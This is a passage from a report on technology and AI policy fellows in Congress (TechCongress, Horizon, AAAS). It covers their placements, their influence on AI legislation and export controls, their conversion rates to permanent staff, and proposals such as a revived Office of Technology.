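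The only established fact, then, is that the fellow worked in the office. It is fair to criticize the office for secrecy because it refused to answer, but the refusal isn't evidence that the fellow wrote the plan. Blumenthal could have heard about licensing without a fellow, since the idea had also reached Congress by other routes. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND think tank, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside Congress and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. RAND, like Horizon, received money from Open Philanthropy, so critics of that network may see Alstott's proposal as part of the same campaign. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

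Senator Ron Wyden's office also had fellows that month and took nearly the opposite position. Its *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary* presented the reintroduced bill as an alternative to "burdensome licensing regimes" and new agencies. This counts against the idea that hosting an AI fellow pushes an office toward licensing, though Wyden's fellows came from TechCongress and AAAS, not Horizon.

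### Advice to Senate leaders

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote a broad law on it. Between September and December 2023, he and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed AI Insight Forums, where senators questioned 165 guests, including executives, researchers and union representatives. The topics ranged from copyright and elections to "doomsday scenarios" and national security, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*.

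Photographs from the September forum show at least two Horizon fellows in the room, one from Rounds's office and one from Heinrich's. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro he was surprised by how well informed the senators were and how strong their questions were. He also saw around 80 congressional staff members taking notes. Fellows may well have helped prepare some of the questions, which is ordinary work for them. But two fellows are a small part of such a crowd, and senators had been hearing about ChatGPT for a year by then.

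At the final forum, Schumer called the plan to write comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious." The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024 that left most of the lawmaking to the committees, and Congress did not pass a comprehensive law.

The six AAAS AI fellows reached the Senate that autumn. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) says they came from universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Five had doctorates. Their hosts were:

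- Martin Heinrich, Democrat of New Mexico
- Mike Rounds, Republican of South Dakota
- Ron Wyden, Democrat of Oregon
- Mark Kelly, Democrat of Arizona
- Bill Cassidy, Republican of Louisiana
- the Senate Banking Committee, whose chair was Sherrod Brown, Democrat of Ohio

Heinrich and Rounds were also running the forums. The offices that hosted fellows said little about what the fellows did. When Bordelon asked, an aide to Wyden praised the office's past AAAS fellows and said that Wyden set the direction of its technology work. Brown's spokesperson said the senator had long benefited from working with fellows. Neither reply mentioned a bill, a hearing or a memo, and the other four offices did not respond. The fellow in Wyden's office arrived only weeks before Wyden reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, too late to have shaped much of it.

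Other offices gave slightly more detail about their fellows in 2023. Young's Horizon fellow was a biosecurity specialist with "limited involvement in AI policymaking" who mostly supported Young's work on a national commission on biotechnology. This weakens the impression that Horizon had an AI adviser with each of Schumer's three main lieutenants. The House Science Committee said its Horizon AI fellow worked under its policy staff on priorities including innovation and trustworthy AI. TechCongress fellows also worked on AI policy that year at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the office of John Thune, the second-ranking Senate Republican.

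The clearest connection between a fellow and a law that passed involves the CHIPS and Science Act, which in 2022 subsidized American chip factories and authorized research, including research on AI. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that the committee's Horizon fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on policy related to the act. The aide did not say whether that meant helping to write the law or overseeing how agencies carried it out.

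### Export controls and other recent work

Since 2025 several TechCongress fellows have worked on export controls for AI chips. Rahul Hebbar, a computer scientist, worked on them for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025, and Alexander Koch did the same there in 2026. Akash Wasil, who had worked on AI policy and national security, covered chips for the House select committee on competition with China in 2025, and Hope Mango followed in 2026.

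The Foreign Affairs Committee writes the House's export control bills, so a fellow there can work on text that may become law. The select committee investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send a bill to the House floor. TechCongress lists the fellows' subjects but does not link them to particular bills or investigations. As with the Horizon fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office, the placements show that the offices had specialist help available when they worked on chips.

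In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced AI models. Trahan had a TechCongress fellow that spring, Matthew McMillan, but TechCongress lists his subject as consumer protection with a focus on privacy. He may have helped with the draft, since small offices divide up large projects, but his listed assignment isn't evidence that he did.

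TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* also lists six AI Security Fellows, who work on AI full-time in the executive branch rather than in Congress. Most are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models. They have specialist jobs that a member's personal office could hardly offer. One leads the center's work on the security of AI agents, and another works with AI developers to evaluate models for national security risks.

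Fellows have also begun to work on how congressional offices use AI. Evan Straka, a 2026 fellow with Senator Mark Warner, covers AI and the future of work and is helping to develop AI tools that staff can use to research and track information.

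## What stays in Congress when a fellowship ends

When a fellowship ends, Congress loses the fellow's knowledge unless an office there hires the fellow, which is known as conversion. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* counted 35 conversions among 130 fellows placed, or 27 percent. Five of the 35 came from the 2025 class of 14, a rate of 36 percent. One hire more or less would change that class's rate by seven percentage points, so the higher rate may be due to chance.

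TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", but the figure almost certainly counts everyone who ever converted from fellow to staffer. Earlier that year, TechCongress had said that 30 of 123 fellows "have converted" and that the rest had gone on to other careers. It then added five new hires to the 30 without subtracting anyone who had left. The total probably includes Lenhart, who stayed in Congress after her fellowship and left in 2023. TechCongress doesn't say how many of the 35 are still there. The 130 looks rounded up, since no new class began between the two counts. With 123 as the base, the rate is 28 percent.

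Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to remain in Congress but just under a third were able to. Moore blamed tight staff budgets.

TechCongress originally expected fellows to work on hard problems for a year and then return to industry. *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of TechCongress's funders, explains that Moore changed this aim because he had come to believe that a technologist's output triples with each year in Congress. By that estimate, someone in their fourth year produces 27 times as much as a new fellow. Nobody measured this, and the exact multiples are hard to take seriously. But new fellows do have a lot to learn about procedure, and they spend part of their only year looking for a congressional office to work in.

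Technologists can contribute more when they stay in Congress longer, as Joel Burke did. He began as a fellow with Representative August Pfluger in January 2022 and later worked for Senator Mike Rounds on the AI Insight Forums and several amendments to the annual defense bill. In an essay for TechCongress, he recalls seeing amendments he drafted become law. He now works for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

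Moore wanted about 60 technologists on the congressional payroll by 2026, which he thought would be enough to have one present whenever Congress discussed a policy. There were seven among roughly 3,500 staff members in 2015, and just under 30 by the autumn of 2023. In 2022 TechCongress announced that it would place 120 more fellows by 2026 and convert 40 of them to congressional staff. By June 2026 it had placed only about 75 more. In December 2025 it reported 35 conversions in total, but 15 of those, or about 20 by another account, came before the announcement, so only 15 to 20 were new.

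The shortfall comes mostly from small classes. TechCongress had planned on 24 fellows a year, but 14 started in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Between a quarter and a third of the fellows placed from 2022 through 2025 seem to have joined the permanent staff, which is not far below the one-third target. At roughly $200,000 per fellow and a 27 percent conversion rate, donors spend more than $700,000 for each fellow who stays, though that sum also pays for a year of work from the fellows who leave.

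AAAS and Horizon don't appear to publish comparable rates for their congressional fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow, but one case is weak evidence about the program. A donor or host office comparing the three programs should ask how many fellows from each class were on the congressional payroll one year and three years after their fellowships ended.

### Jobs after the fellowship

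Three of the five 2025 fellows who converted took jobs closely tied to AI, though none works on AI alone. After his fellowship with Senator Rounds, Connor Sandagata stayed in Congress but changed offices, becoming a policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on AI, export controls and permits for data centers.

Ilona Bodnar stayed with the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where she had worked on cybersecurity for the minority staff. She now also covers AI, quantum computing and the government's technology purchases. Rahul Hebbar stayed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a professional staff member and continued to work on technology export controls. The other two, Dhruv Kathuria and Joshua Chavez, became legislative assistants to Representatives Jan Schakowsky and John McGuire.

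Even these jobs are not very permanent, because a job in a personal office ends when the member leaves office. Lummis and Schakowsky both decided not to run again in 2026. Unless Sandagata and Kathuria have already changed jobs, they will need new employers in January 2027, about a year after they were counted as conversions.

Committee jobs depend on elections too. Democrats take over the House majority that month, Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The majority hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose most of the House's few AI experts, according to Irwin (2026) in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*. Republicans on each committee will have fewer jobs to fill, including those on Foreign Affairs, where Hebbar works for the Republican side.

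The 2026 fellows finish between October and December, just as the new majority starts hiring. The eight who worked for Democrats have a better chance of a committee job than fellows usually do. Those who worked for Republicans will be competing with experienced committee staff who have just lost their jobs. Because TechCongress places fellows with both parties, some of its alumni can benefit whichever party wins.

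### The stopgap argument

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, objects that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up the knowledge it needs on a subject as complex as AI. "You get what you pay for," he told Bordelon. He thinks Congress should pay for its own experts instead of relying on what others are willing to provide.

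Zach Graves, himself a critic of company-sponsored fellows, replied that fellowships are a valuable stopgap while committees lack expertise. He didn't think the arrangement was ideal, but he preferred it to having nobody, since Congress seemed unlikely to fund many permanent technologists.

Nearly three-quarters of TechCongress fellows leave Congress, which supports Kosar's point about lost knowledge. But that doesn't show that Congress would hire more experts if the fellowships closed. In 2015, the year before the first TechCongress fellows arrived, House committees had 1,255 employees by the count in Lenhart's chart, three fewer than after the 1995 cuts. Two decades with few outside technologists had not led the House to rebuild its committee staffs. The number had fallen further by 2023, so the fellows' presence did not prompt much hiring either.

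Kosar's view in 2026 was closer to Graves's. He told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly good, especially when they persuaded technical people to stay in government, but he asked why Congress didn't hire such people itself.

Congress has tried paying for fellows with public money. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 let the Defense Department create a Technology and National Security Fellowship, with one-year posts in the department or in congressional offices that work on defense. Moore said TechCongress was the model. The program doesn't rely on private donors, but its posts are still short, and the advisers it places in Congress are paid by a department that Congress is supposed to oversee.

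Moore also proposed cheaper improvements in his 2021 *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*. He wanted a public register of fellows that listed their expertise and the original source of their pay, so that staff elsewhere in Congress could find them. He asked Congress to let offices sponsor fellows' security clearances, which would allow fellows to do work they often can't do now.

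### Temporary programs as proof of concept

TechCongress has twice used a temporary program to argue for permanent government jobs. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic forced Congress to work remotely, TechCongress recruited a small team for a ten-month Congressional Digital Service Fellowship. The team worked with the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress and wrote a report on the pilot. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship*, the ultimate goal was to show that Congress needed its own digital service.

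In January 2022 the House's chief administrative officer announced a House Digital Service, according to Government Executive's *The Hill Gets Serious About Digital Services* (2022). The office first advertised for a product manager, a designer and a software engineer. It also brought in people from TechCongress and the U.S. Digital Service, which did similar work for federal agencies.

Moore called the new House Digital Service "a direct result" of the fellows' work. They deserve some of the credit, but the leaders of both parties in the House had already proposed a digital service, and the select committee had recommended a task force to study the need for one. The fellows gave these supporters a working example. The House Digital Service also doesn't fill the gap in AI policy, because it doesn't advise members on what an AI law should say. Its notice on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site,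 describes a team that develops software, analyzes data and finds technology for congressional offices.

The second attempt was in the executive branch. In 2024 TechCongress announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship that would put experienced technologists in federal agencies for a year with a $190,000 stipend. That is almost twice what a senior congressional fellow received in 2026. TechCongress hoped to show agencies that jobs in AI safety were worth funding.

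The plan depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave agencies the work the fellows were supposed to help with. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. TechCongress still placed six fellows, mostly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

TechCongress also renamed its program, probably to match the new administration's language. The web page said "AI Safety" in December 2024 and "AI Security" by August 2026. The AI Security Fellowship on TechCongress's list of programs is therefore the 2024 program, which is closed to applicants, and not a new specialist track for Congress.

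The goal was to create permanent positions. The fellows got real technical jobs, but TechCongress reports no permanent position created as a result. The digital service had support from both parties in the institution that would fund it, while the AI fellowship relied on a presidential order that the next president could cancel.

### Permanent alternatives

The main proposals differ greatly in scale and in whom they would serve. TechCongress is included for comparison:

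| Option | Who gets the advice | Size or cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) technology team | Congress as a whole | More than 100 staff | Operating since 2019 |
| Congressional Office of Technology | Congress as a whole | $6 million requested to restart the old office; Graves puts a full equivalent near $100 million a year | Bill introduced October 29 |
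| Larger House committee staffs | Committees, chiefly the majority | 777 more people to return to the 1994 level | No plan from House leaders |
| Representative Moran's AI fellow | One House member | One paid position | Recruiting for 2027 |
| TechCongress | Host offices | About $2.9 million in 2024 | 15 fellows placed in 2026 |

GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 with 49 people to take over the work of the closed OTA. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. A review that year by the National Academy of Public Administration found that Congress still lacked several kinds of help, including consultation, shorter reports and early warning of new technologies. It recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating an advisory office. Takano (2024) told House appropriators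 that, by April 2024, Congress had strengthened the agencies but had not created the office.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor of the Congressional Office of Technology bill, H.R. 10946, which would revive the OTA under a new name. Its other sponsors are three Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. One of the Democrats, Sean Casten, gave a good argument for an office over a single expert. In the announcement from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), he said he could judge energy technology but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread genetic changes through wild populations. A fellow has the same limits, which an office with staff from many fields would avoid.

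The bill also tries to fix the old office's slowness by requiring answers to questions within two weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would also write longer assessments, and both parties would share in governing it. But its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year, according to Will (2026), *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. The new office could therefore have the same turnover and conflicts of interest as the fellowships, although permanent colleagues could preserve what the visitors learned.

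Money and time are the larger obstacles. The bill specifies no funding. The $6 million that Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) requested for fiscal year 2026 would be a small start, since the OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million today. A House committee had approved money for the office before, but the final spending law left it out. Congress also had only about two months left in its term to pass the bill. Takano can reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, but that may not be enough, because an earlier version died in committee when Democrats last controlled the House, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022).

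Lenhart wants to put experts back on committee staffs. With too few specialists, she argues, investigations are reduced to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media, while lobbyists shape or even write the bills. She contrasts this with the July 2020 antitrust hearing, where staff research led to questions so specific that they caught the technology companies' chief executives off guard. Committee staff can use what they know directly in a bill, which an advisory office can't do.

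Lenhart's plan would be the biggest change and probably the hardest to achieve. Restoring the 1994 staffing level would take 777 more people, almost 15 times the number of AAAS and TechCongress fellows on Capitol Hill in spring 2026. Committees would choose whether to hire technologists for those jobs. Lenhart expects Hakeem Jeffries to become Speaker in January. He promised that Congress would check the executive branch, but she notes that his list of priorities included no plan to rebuild congressional staff.

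In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised a paid AI policy fellowship in his Washington office for the Congress that begins in January. The fellow will work only on AI, alongside the aide who already covers it among other subjects. Irwin found no other House member who directly employs someone solely for AI, though she reports that others may follow. Moran has introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but he doesn't sit on the committees whose staff handle major AI legislation, so he has a practical reason to hire his own AI fellow.
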